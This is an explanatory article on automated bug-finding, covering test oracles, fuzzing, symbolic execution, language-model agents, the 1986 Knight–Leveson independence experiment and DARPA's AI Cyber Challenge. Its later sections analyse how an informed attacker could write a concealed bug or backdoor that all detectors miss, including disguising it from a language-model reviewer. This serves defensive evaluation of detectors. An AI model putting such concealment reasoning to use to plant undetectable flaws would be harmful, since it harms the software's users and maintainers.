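# Automated bug-finding by independent AI systems, and whether diverse search methods make bugs harder to conceal

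## Bugs, detectors and independence

Automated bug-finding uses programs to search other programs for defects. Developers have long relied on tools that test software with many generated inputs or compare its source code with known patterns of error, and they now also use language models. The AI company Anthropic had put its model Claude Mythos 5 into a security product, Claude Security, by August 2026, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

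A detector is anything that reports suspected bugs, whether a tool, a language model or a person. Several quite different detectors can search the same code. The chance that a subtle bug survives all of them depends on how often each one misses a bug and how far they miss the same ones. Deliberately hidden bugs raise a separate question, because the person hiding a bug can choose it with the detectors in mind.

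A bug is a departure from what a program should do, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. A detector's recall is the share of the real bugs in a set that it finds. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) tested a system that combines language models with a fuzzer. The system found 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark, a recall of 90%. It found only 9 of the 12 that its developers rated hard, but 27 of the other 28. It also found 41 apparently new vulnerabilities in 19 open-source projects outside the benchmark, and maintainers had confirmed 26 of them. The other 15 may include false positives (reports of bugs that don't exist), or maintainers may not have responded yet.

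Recall can't be calculated from the 41 because nobody knows how many bugs those projects contain. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of existing benchmarks in *SWE-Test*. They instead ask a model for an input that makes a program reach a chosen branch of its code, because the answer can be checked automatically by running the program on that input.

### Deciding that behaviour is wrong

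Every detector needs some way to tell wrong behaviour from right, which testers call an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the difficulty of supplying one. Barr and colleagues define a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", as one that always gives the right answer, but say nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Practical oracles judge some behaviour and leave the rest undecided.

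The short C function below computes what a shop's customer pays, in cents. Members get a percentage off based on their tier (0 for none, 1 for silver, 2 for gold), and a coupon adds its own percentage.

```
int final_price(int price, int tier, int coupon) {
    static const int percent[3] = {0, 10, 25};
    int off = percent[tier] + coupon;
    int result = price - price * off / 100;
    assert(result >= 0);
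    return result;
}
```

Five calls to this function go wrong, or arguably do. The table runs from the clearest oracle to the haziest.

| Oracle | Price, tier, coupon | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or illegal memory access | 1000, 3, 0 | The function reads a fourth entry from a three-entry array |
| Written assertion | 1000, 2, 80 | The discount reaches 105%, the result is −50 and the assertion fails |
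| Second implementation | 1000, 2, 10 | The result is 650; a version that applies the coupon to the already reduced price gives 675 |
| Unwritten intention | 1000, 0, 60 | The result is 400, although the owner never meant to sell below half price |
| Opinion about design | 999, 1, 0 | The result is 900, because whole-number division drops 0.9 cents of the discount |

The first call needs no knowledge of shops. Barr and colleagues call such an oracle implicit because it rests on general facts, such as the fact that a buffer overflow (an access past the end of a block of memory) is nearly always an error. Buffer overflows are memory errors, to which major operating-system and browser vendors attribute 65–70% of the vulnerabilities reported in recent years, according to *MallocSan* (2026). A spatial memory error reaches outside the object the program meant to use, as tier 3 does here. A temporal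 error uses an object outside its lifetime, for example after the program has released the memory.

An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code to be checked as the program runs. It catches only the errors its author thought to check for, and only in versions of the program that include it. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The programmers had written the right assertion to catch it, but the release build, which is the version users run, leaves such assertions out.

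Comparing a program with a second implementation requires no written rule. If one version returns 650 and the other 675, the comparison shows that they differ but not which is wrong. It also misses mistakes that both versions share.

The half-price sale is a logic bug, a violation of an intended rule that need not cause a crash. Nothing in the code mentions half price, so a detector has to get the rule from documentation, neighbouring code or a person. People can also get such rules wrong. A tool called Daikon monitors a running program and proposes invariants, conditions that should hold whenever the program reaches a given point. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which people misclassified half of Daikon's incorrect invariants.

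Nothing in the code determines whether the last row shows a bug. The customer loses nine-tenths of a cent, which one accountant would call a bug and another a rounding rule. Such disputes are handled in triage, where reports are checked to decide which are real, new and serious. Triage has become a large task in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search for bugs in widely used software.

This ordering concerns symptoms, and one mistake can produce symptoms at several levels. Park and Yun report that, according to V8's own team, the engine's vulnerabilities are usually logic bugs that an attacker can turn into memory corruption. A tool that relies on crashes detects such a bug only if some input makes it cause a crash.

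### What each method takes in and can promise

Fuzzing starts from a program that runs and, usually, some sample inputs. The fuzzer generates large numbers of new inputs, often favouring those that reach code it has not yet exercised, and reports any that cause a failure. Developers usually add a sanitizer, which checks the program's behaviour as it runs. One common design puts forbidden strips of memory, called red-zones, between objects and raises an alarm when the program touches one. Song, Lettner and colleagues (2018), in *SoK*, stress that a sanitizer's result is precise but valid only for a single run. Even in that run, a sanitizer can miss errors. A red-zone checker misses an access that jumps the strip and lands in another valid object, or an overflow inside one object. Song and colleagues give the example of a record that holds a seven-character name followed by a flag marking administrators.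 An attacker can gain administrator rights by getting the program to copy eight characters into the name, which overwrites the flag without touching a red-zone.

A static analyser reads source code and needs no program inputs. It matches the code against patterns, or traces how data flows through it, and reports suspicious lines. In the shop function it might flag `percent[tier]` because nothing checks the tier first, but if every caller already does so, the report is a false positive. A sufficiently cautious analysis can guarantee that if it reports no bugs of a given class, none can occur in any possible run, but it also produces many false positives. Many bug-finding tools give up this guarantee to keep the list of reports short. Park and Yun also point out that a pattern broad enough to match differently written code loses precision, while a narrow one misses other implementations of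 the same flaw.

Symbolic execution, which dates from the mid-1970s, treats the inputs as unknowns. At each branch, the engine follows both paths and records the condition that leads to each. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, to check whether any input can reach a failure along a given path. For a gold member in the shop function, the assertion can fail once the coupon exceeds 75%, and the solver would return a case such as a price of 1000 and a coupon of 80. Anyone can run that case to confirm the failure.

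Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* that an exhaustive search of this kind in principle finds every failing input and raises no false alarms. It is unlikely to scale beyond small programs. Loops can multiply the paths exponentially, solvers fail on non-linear arithmetic, and calls to outside code leave gaps in the formulas. The later survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) likewise treats managing this complexity as critical to practical use. Even a partial search can find bugs that other methods miss. Baldoni and colleagues report that symbolic tools at Microsoft revealed nearly 30% of all the bugs found by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7, and that other program analyses and black-box tests (tests that ignore the program's internals) had missed these. This is direct evidence that a new method can find bugs that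 existing ones overlook, though it doesn't show how many bugs all of them overlooked.

Formal verification checks code, or a mathematical model of it, against a specification, which states what the program is supposed to do. It produces either a machine-checked proof or a proof step that fails. A specification for the shop function might require a result between zero and the original price whenever the tier is 0 to 2, the coupon is 0 to 75 and the price is at most $200,000. The price limit keeps the multiplication within the range of a 32-bit integer. A proof would cover every one of those inputs, including those nobody would think to try. It would still succeed with the half-price bug present, because the specification omits the owner's rule. Barr and colleagues add that many systems have no formal specification, and that an existing one may abstract away behaviour that matters.

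A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as search, a compiler and a debugger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up that Anthropic used for an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic gave the agent an isolated copy of a project with its source code, and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed at a flaw and ran the program to test the guess. It then either stated that no bug existed or submitted a report with a working demonstration. To stop many copies of the agent from finding the same bug, the team assigned each a different file.

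The agent's own verdict does not guarantee that a bug is present or absent. A report becomes trustworthy when a separate oracle confirms it. In tests of the older model Claude Opus 4.6, the team used AddressSanitizer to check for memory-safety bugs, and all 112 bugs it sent to Firefox were real. That result concerns false positives among memory-safety bugs and does not measure what share of the existing bugs the model found.

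Carlini and colleagues also describe a sixteen-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library. Its decoder counts the slices in each frame with a 32-bit number but stores slice numbers in a 16-bit table, where 65535 means "no slice here". A frame with 65,536 slices contains a real slice with that number, so the decoder treats an empty position as a neighbouring slice and writes outside its memory. Ordinary video uses only a handful of slices per frame, and according to Anthropic, every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw. This example can show that methods miss different bugs, but not how often they do, because Anthropic selected it to illustrate its own model.

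Agents also differ from one another. Park and Yun built AFuzz, an agent system that starts from a past bug, identifies its root cause and looks for the same cause elsewhere. In about a month on V8 it found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates. One was the flaw with the missing assertion, in which a compiler inside V8 stores a count in 16 bits. Two branches with 33,000 entries each push the count to 66,000, past the limit of 65,535. Google's own agent, Big Sleep, had already found a closely related bug in another of V8's compilers. Google has not published how Big Sleep works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examined the compiler containing AFuzz's bug and missed the flaw or never looked there.

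Better engineering cannot remove every limit on these methods. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A tool that must always give an answer will therefore sometimes flag sound code or pass faulty code, and its designers can only choose which error to accept.

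### Accidental, planted and concealed bugs

Suppose the shop function once had a line that rejected tiers above 2. If a programmer deleted the line by mistake, the bug is accidental. If a tester deleted it to see whether a detector would find the bug, the bug is planted. If a contributor deleted it during a large tidy-up, intending to exploit the gap later, the bug is concealed. The remaining code is the same in all three cases.

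*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documents 50 actual flaws and classifies flaws partly by how they were introduced. According to *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, the scheme separates inadvertent flaws from intentional ones, then divides the intentional ones into malicious insertions and unintended consequences of deliberate design features.

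Planted bugs let testers measure recall, because the testers have the full list. But planted bugs are less realistic, and Shi and colleagues count the reliance on synthetic bugs among the faults of current benchmarks. Real bugs that are already public may be in a language model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of finding the bug.

Someone who conceals a bug can choose one that is hard to find. Baldoni and colleagues explain that random testing can miss a backdoor, a hidden way past a program's login, because only very specific inputs may reach it. If the shop function had a line that returned a price of 0 for one secret coupon number, that line would run for only one value in about 4.3 billion. Even if a fuzzer tried that value, the program would not crash and the assertion would hold.

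### Multiplying the misses

Suppose three detectors each find 60% of the bugs in a program. Each has a miss probability of 0.4, the chance that it fails to report a given bug. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given bug is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. Out of 1,000 bugs, all three would miss 64, while one detector alone would miss 400.

Detectors are statistically independent here if one detector missing a bug doesn't change the next detector's chance of missing it. Separate makers or different methods do not guarantee this. The three recall figures alone don't determine how many bugs survive. If all three detectors miss the same 400 bugs, those 400 survive and the second and third detectors add nothing. If at least one detector reports each bug, which is also possible with recalls of 60%, none survives. The actual number depends on shared misses, which are bugs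 that several detectors all fail to report. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment drew attention to the problem of correcting for them.

Even if the 6.4% figure is accurate for accidental bugs, it would mislead for concealed ones, because an attacker who can run the same three detectors in private can keep drafting bugs and submit only one that all three miss. If the drafts resembled accidental bugs and the detectors' misses were independent, this would take about 16 drafts on average (1 ÷ 0.064), or about 39 with a fourth detector of the same recall. The extra work may deter some attackers, and it grows if they cannot obtain the detectors beforehand. The calculations for accidental and concealed bugs both assume that the misses are independent. The eight cases that follow test that assumption.

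## Why independent efforts fail together: the 1986 Knight–Leveson experiment

N-version programming builds reliable software from several programs that different people write separately to the same specification. All the programs run on each input, and a voter compares their results and outputs the majority answer. With three programs, a bug in one does no harm as long as the other two are right. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in the late 1970s, borrowing the idea from hardware designers who use three copies of critical components.

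If two programs fail independently, and each fails on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one input in a million. Avizienis called the idea behind this the "fundamental conjecture" of N-version programming, which holds that if programmers work independently, their faults will seldom produce similar errors in two or more versions.

Engineers relied on the conjecture before anyone had tested it rigorously. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), list several early uses. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs disagreed. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their outputs differed. Some advocates also wanted to test two versions by comparing their outputs, taking agreement as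 a sign that both were correct. This is the comparison oracle from the shop example, which misses mistakes that both versions share.

Knight and Leveson point out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that Avizienis never quantified "low probability", which left the conjecture too vague to test. They instead tested statistical independence, a more precise claim that some engineers were already assuming in their reliability calculations.

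### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

The programmers were graduate students and final-year undergraduates, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes, given as points on a plane, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition depends on whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

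Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered their questions by email. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, which gave the researchers a chance to clear up ambiguities in the specification. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. A finished program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each program was given a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

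All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. The worst program failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

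The test of independence starts from each program's own failure rate. Write p₁ to p₂₇ for these rates. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum of 27 terms, each of which is one program's failure rate multiplied by the success rates of the other 26. The probability that two or more fail is therefore P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Multiplying P by a million gives the expected number of inputs with a shared failure. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives this number as 127, but Knight and Leveson observed 1,255.

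They measured the gap in standard deviations:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed number of shared failures and n is the number of inputs. The result was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than others. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. Program 20 failed 936 times in the million tests, so independence predicts about 0.3 shared failures for this pair. Programs 6 and 22 failed 1,149 and 9,656 times and shared 15 failures, close to the 11 that independence predicts. Nobody could have known in advance which pair would share more failures, since both pairs consisted of one program from a Virginia student and one from an Irvine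 student, written in isolation.

### How separate programmers made the same mistakes

The million runs exposed 45 faults, and Knight and Leveson estimated that about half of them involved two or more programs. Some were ordinary programming mistakes. One program passed the wrong array index to a function, `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, and still failed only 1,297 times.

The shared faults tended to be subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but all the programs had to use a supplied function that compared numbers with limited precision, and the cosines of small angles are nearly equal. For example, the cosines of 0.0005 and 0.001 radians differ by less than one part in a million, so a comparison that ignores differences that small treats the two angles as the same.

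Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two lie either in the same direction (an angle of 0 degrees) or in opposite directions (180 degrees). More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, because the surrounding code differed, but all 37 were among the 231.

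Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault, and offered two other explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Alternatively, programmers may also make many unrelated mistakes, but compilers and ordinary testing remove most of those and leave the shared ones. If the second explanation is right, the bugs remaining in any program that people have already searched heavily would disproportionately be ones that searchers tend to miss together.

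In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) confirmed that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. They also found programs that failed on the same inputs because of apparently different errors. Certain special cases were difficult at several steps in the calculation, so two programmers could make mistakes at different steps that the same unusual input would expose. Two detectors could likewise miss the same bug for unrelated reasons. A fuzzer might never generate the rare input that triggers it, and a human reviewer might never think of that input.

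### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students disputed the experiment for several years. They argued that their own work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results. In their largest study, they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail together. They found no UCLA paper that had tested independence statistically. A NASA-led group had done so, using 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, and it also rejected independence. The group's programmers followed a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the team.

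The critics also objected that the experiment prescribed no development method and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that those tests only screened programs for the experiment and that the students had already done their own testing. They added that their average program failed on 0.0007 of its inputs, compared with 0.27 in an earlier experiment by Kelly. They conceded that Kelly may have chosen harder inputs, which makes this comparison weak.

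Another objection was that a six-page specification, which one student had satisfied in 327 lines of code, left little room for programs to differ. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages. The reply to this objection is more convincing, because much of the extra length consisted of instructions about which algorithms to use and which intermediate results to produce. The UCLA team itself had written that this limited the diversity of its programs.

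All these experiments used students, so neither side could say how professional programmers would have done. Knight and Leveson mention one participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none, but that is a single pair. No one had run a controlled comparison of development methods either, so the critics' belief that a stricter process would remove most shared faults remained untested, though the NASA result counts against it.

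Extra versions did improve reliability in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. When they combined their programs in threes and used the majority's answer, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, an improvement of about 18 times. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to roughly 0.000001. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini similarly write that diversity clearly improves reliability, but that researchers don't agree on how much.

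### The same specification, given to coding agents

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They asked each model to write the program three times, once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

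Twenty-seven programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). The ratio is lower than in 1986, but this count is a poor measure of how strongly failures cluster, because it records an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The 13 Pascal programs alone shared failures on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 2.7.

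In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of this came from one geometric calculation. Two of the 15 conditions require a program to find the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the triangle is nearly flat. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly conclude that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

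Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method is useful, since voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of all the failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 times. Any two correct programs would outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for voting. The worst three-program group failed on 419 inputs, the same number on which the Pascal programs failed together, so the circle mistake probably caused both. Choosing OpenAI's Codex, one of the five agent systems, would have helped more than voting, since none of its 11 accepted programs ever failed.

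This study used only one specification, with only one program for each combination of model and language. The specification has been public since 1986, so some models may have been trained on solutions to it.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), collected solutions to 224 programming-contest problems from twelve models in five programming languages. None was among the largest models available. The team kept the solutions that passed three basic tests, combined them in threes and measured how much a majority vote improved reliability. They then divided that gain by the gain that independent failures would have produced.

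The vote delivered 0.43 of the gain expected under independence. The figure was 0.27 when all three solutions came from the same model and 0.44 when they came from at least two. Groups of five did no better, at 0.24 and 0.44 respectively. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the prompt had little effect, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. The best pair of models was also slightly less reliable than the strongest model alone, at 0.97 against 0.98.

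Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. For one problem about points on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Programs that fail in different ways can therefore still share a cause. The 1990 analysis found the converse, with different causes behind one set of failures.

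Both studies concern models that write programs. Models that look for bugs in existing programs may overlap more or less than these do, and two 2026 experiments measure that overlap directly.

### Why a second pass adds less than expected

The same mathematics describes a detector that misses some bugs and a program that fails on some inputs. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee developed it for programs in 1985. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it in 1989 to programs written by deliberately different methods. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, applies it to methods for finding faults in a single program.

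Suppose we draw a bug x at random from some population of bugs, and let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that detectors A and B, respectively, miss it. These are probabilities because a fuzzer generates inputs at random and a language model's answers vary from run to run, so the same detector can find a bug on one run and miss it on another. The average of a(x) over all the bugs, written E[a], is A's overall miss probability, or one minus its recall.

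The derivation needs one assumption: once the bug is fixed, A's result has no effect on B's. Both detectors then miss bug x with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaging over the bugs gives

P(both miss) = E[a × b] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The last term is the covariance, which is E[a × b] minus E[a] × E[b]. It is positive if the bugs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if B does well where A does badly. Multiplying the two average miss probabilities, as the three-detector example did earlier, amounts to assuming that the covariance is zero.

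If the second pass uses the same method as the first, b equals a, and the formula becomes

P(both miss) = E[a]² + Var(a).

The variance measures how much the bugs differ in difficulty. It is zero if every bug is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and two passes of one method miss more than simple multiplication predicts. This happens even if the two passes share no information. If the first pass misses a bug, that bug is probably one of the hard ones, and the second pass will probably miss it too. The students in the 1986 experiment could have produced correlated failures in the same way, without copying or sharing a teacher.

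The 1986 data show how large the variance can be. The average program failed on 0.0007 of the inputs, and squaring that gives about 0.5 shared failures per million inputs. Averaged over all 351 pairs, two programs failed together on about 13 inputs per million, and nearly all of that comes from the variance term.

A tool that always gives the same output is the extreme case. Its probability of missing a given bug is either 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing. A second run of an unchanged static analyser on the same code therefore misses exactly the bugs that the first run missed.

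The assumption about fixed bugs still holds when something in the code can mislead both detectors. A misleading comment beside a bug, for example, raises both a(x) and b(x), so the covariance already includes its effect. The assumption fails if one detector's run affects the other's, as when agents share notes and one persuades another that a file is safe. It also fails if a one-off accident, such as a faulty build, spoils both runs.

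*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that, in Littlewood and Miller's model, what is difficult for one method may be easy for another. The covariance between the methods' difficulties can then be negative, in which case the combination does better than it would if the methods failed independently, a result that repeating one method can't achieve.

Since (a − b)² is never negative, E[a × b] can't exceed the average of E[a²] and E[b²]. So running A and B once each is at least as good as the average of running A twice and running B twice. But it can be worse than running the better detector twice. If A misses each bug with probability 0.1 and B misses each bug with probability 0.9, two passes of A miss 1% of the bugs, while one pass of each misses 9%.

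### A random bug and an attacker's bug

As a simple example, half the bugs in a program are of type X and half are of type Y. Detector A misses a type X bug with probability 0.1 and a type Y bug with probability 0.9. Detector B does the reverse. A might be a fuzzer that is good at finding memory errors, and B a language model that is good at spotting broken business rules.

Each detector misses half the bugs overall, so simple multiplication predicts that two passes will miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of them. The correct figures are different:

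| Passes | Misses type X | Misses type Y | Misses a random bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A twice | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| A and B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The variance of A's miss probability is 0.16, which accounts for the rise from 0.25 to 0.41. The covariance between A's and B's miss probabilities is −0.16, which accounts for the fall to 0.09. Although A and B have identical recall, replacing the second pass of A with a pass of B removes more than three-quarters of the surviving bugs.

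Even after ten passes by A, about 35% of type Y bugs remain, though almost no type X bugs do, so roughly 17% of all the bugs survive. Multiplying 0.5 by itself ten times would give an estimate of 0.1%.

These averages apply to the mix of bug types that programmers produce by accident, but an attacker who wants to hide a bug can choose its type. Against two passes of A, the attacker writes a type Y bug, which survives with probability 0.81 instead of the average 0.41. Against A and B together, each type survives with probability 0.09, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing. In this example, using B instead of a second pass of A helps even more against an attacker than against accidental bugs.

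That result depends on X and Y being the only types available. If there is also a type Z that both detectors miss with probability 0.9, an attacker who uses it gets past A and B with probability 0.81, the same as if the defender had run A twice. The shop program's secret coupon number, which a fuzzer is already very unlikely to find, could be a type Z bug if its author also made it look like an ordinary promotion to a language model.

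Type Z could be so rare among accidental bugs that it would barely affect ordinary measurements. If Z makes up 1% of accidental bugs and X and Y share the rest equally, A and B together miss 9.7% of them instead of 9%. The attacker's chance of success still rises from 9% to 81%. A benchmark with a few dozen bugs might well contain no example of Z.

The defender's average result against accidental bugs is E[a × b], which weights each type of bug by how often it occurs. The result against an informed attacker is the largest value of a(x) × b(x) among the bugs the attacker can write, regardless of how often each type occurs.

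The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose a detector C always misses 1% of accidental bugs and misses each of the others with probability 0.1. Two passes of C let through about 2% of accidental bugs, while A and B let through 9% in the version of the example without type Z, so C is better for accidental bugs. But an attacker who knows C's blind spot succeeds every time, compared with 9% of the time against A and B.

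The attacker needs to know about the blind spot. An attacker who can't test the detectors and picks a bug type at random faces the average again if the picks match the proportions of accidental bugs. The formula also leaves out the need to find a bug of the right type that is worth exploiting and fits plausibly into the code.

Average recall and resistance to concealment are therefore different quantities. A test on accidental or planted bugs can estimate recall for bugs like those in the test. To estimate resistance to concealment, someone with an attacker's freedom and knowledge has to search for a bug that all the detectors miss.

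## Seven autonomous systems on the same planted bugs: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. All seven systems searched the same code, so their misses can be compared much as Knight and Leveson compared their programs' failures.

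Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, studied the final using the organizers' database, the source code of all seven systems and discussions with every team. The researchers, several of whom belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta, sent drafts to the other teams for checking.

### The challenges and the scoring

The final ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects, which ranged from libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads photo metadata, to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines. The challenges contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java.

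In 16 challenges, a vulnerability could be anywhere in the project, and the systems had 12 hours to search. The other 32 challenges came with a set of code changes, as if a contributor had just submitted them, and the systems had six hours to find any bug the changes introduced. Eight of these 32 challenges contained no planted bug. The organizers wrote most of the planted bugs by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities, because language models might have memorized the originals.

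A system earned points for finding a vulnerability only if it submitted an input that made the program fail. The organizers ran the input and looked for a crash, an exception, a sanitizer alarm or, in some challenges, a timeout. A working input was worth up to two points and a correct patch up to six. Systems could submit a patch without an input, and the organizers tested each patch against every team's inputs.

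A team's score for the whole challenge fell by 6% if half of its submissions were wrong and by 13% if 60% were. The South Korean and American company Theori lost 16.3 points to this penalty and finished third, 8.7 points behind the security company Trail of Bits.

Every scored challenge included at least one harness, a small program that passes an input to part of the project. The harnesses followed the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Bugs in code that no harness could reach were outside the competition.

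### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds. For an image library, these might be small image files. The fuzzer copies a seed and changes it at random, perhaps by flipping a bit, deleting a few bytes or inserting part of another seed. It then runs the harness on the new input. Instructions that the compiler added to the program record which branches the run takes.

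If the input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Otherwise it usually discards the input. If the program crashes or a sanitizer reports an error, the fuzzer saves the input as evidence of a bug. It then repeats the process with another seed.

Keeping inputs that make partial progress greatly reduces guessing. Suppose a program reaches a bug only if the input is a particular four-letter word, and it checks the word one letter at a time. A random four-byte input has one chance in about 4.3 billion of passing. A fuzzer that changes one randomly chosen byte at a time has one chance in 1,024 of getting the next letter right. Each correct letter opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and needs about 4,000 tries to find the whole word. If the program compares all four letters in a single step, partial matches reach no new branch, and the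 fuzzer has to guess the whole word at once. The shop program's secret coupon number is hard to find for the same reason.

The teams used several methods to get past such checks. Four teams built dictionaries of words and values that the program might expect. Team Atlanta also combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which can solve for the required value. Six teams had a language model write Python scripts to generate seed inputs. Such a script can calculate a length or compress a block of data correctly.

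### How a model-led search works

In a model-led search, a language model first flags suspicious code. It may read the source on its own or start from a static analyser's warnings. Some systems also gave it a list of sinks, which are operations, such as running a system command, that become dangerous if an attacker controls the data reaching them.

The system then filters the candidates, since trying to trigger every one would cost too much. Theori's system, RoboDuck, measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. The academic team Shellphish combined weighted votes from several tools and models. Voting reduces false positives, but it can discard a real bug that only one tool or model detects, and diverse detectors are most useful for finding bugs of that kind.

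The next task is to build an input that makes the program execute the suspicious code, then adjust it until it triggers the fault. Three teams gave these two steps to separate agents. An agent could read the chain of function calls leading to the code, run the program, inspect its state in a debugger and try again.

One planted bug in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, let an attacker run system commands, but the malicious data had to arrive in compressed form. Random changes to compressed data usually just corrupt it, but a model that handles the format correctly can write the malicious text first and then compress it.

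Five teams also passed the model's attempts, including the failed ones, to their fuzzers. A model might build a valid PDF but choose the wrong length for the field that overflows, and a fuzzer can quickly try thousands of other lengths. In the other direction, three teams gave the model a record of which code their fuzzers had covered, and some of them also passed on inputs that had reached the suspicious code without triggering the bug.

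This exchange can find bugs that neither pipeline would find alone. It also means that the two pipelines do not count as separate passes.

### Atlantis and its simpler rivals

Team Atlanta included almost any method that had found something the others had missed. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting system. For C projects, Atlantis ran three general-purpose fuzzers in parallel, because each worked better on some programs than on others. A central service merged their inputs, removed duplicates and sent the useful ones back to all three fuzzers. Atlantis also had a fuzzer that steered towards chosen code, two symbolic-execution engines, several model agents and a separate search system that handled both languages.

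The team's logs give a rough idea of what this variety added. In C projects, the two-language system produced 76 of the inputs that passed the organizers' checks and the C system produced 18. In Java, the two-language system produced 8 and the Java system 15. The C system also produced 68 duplicates of earlier finds, compared with one from the two-language system. But the logs were incomplete, and only the first module to find a bug received credit, so the logs cannot be used to determine how many bugs Atlantis would have missed without a given module.

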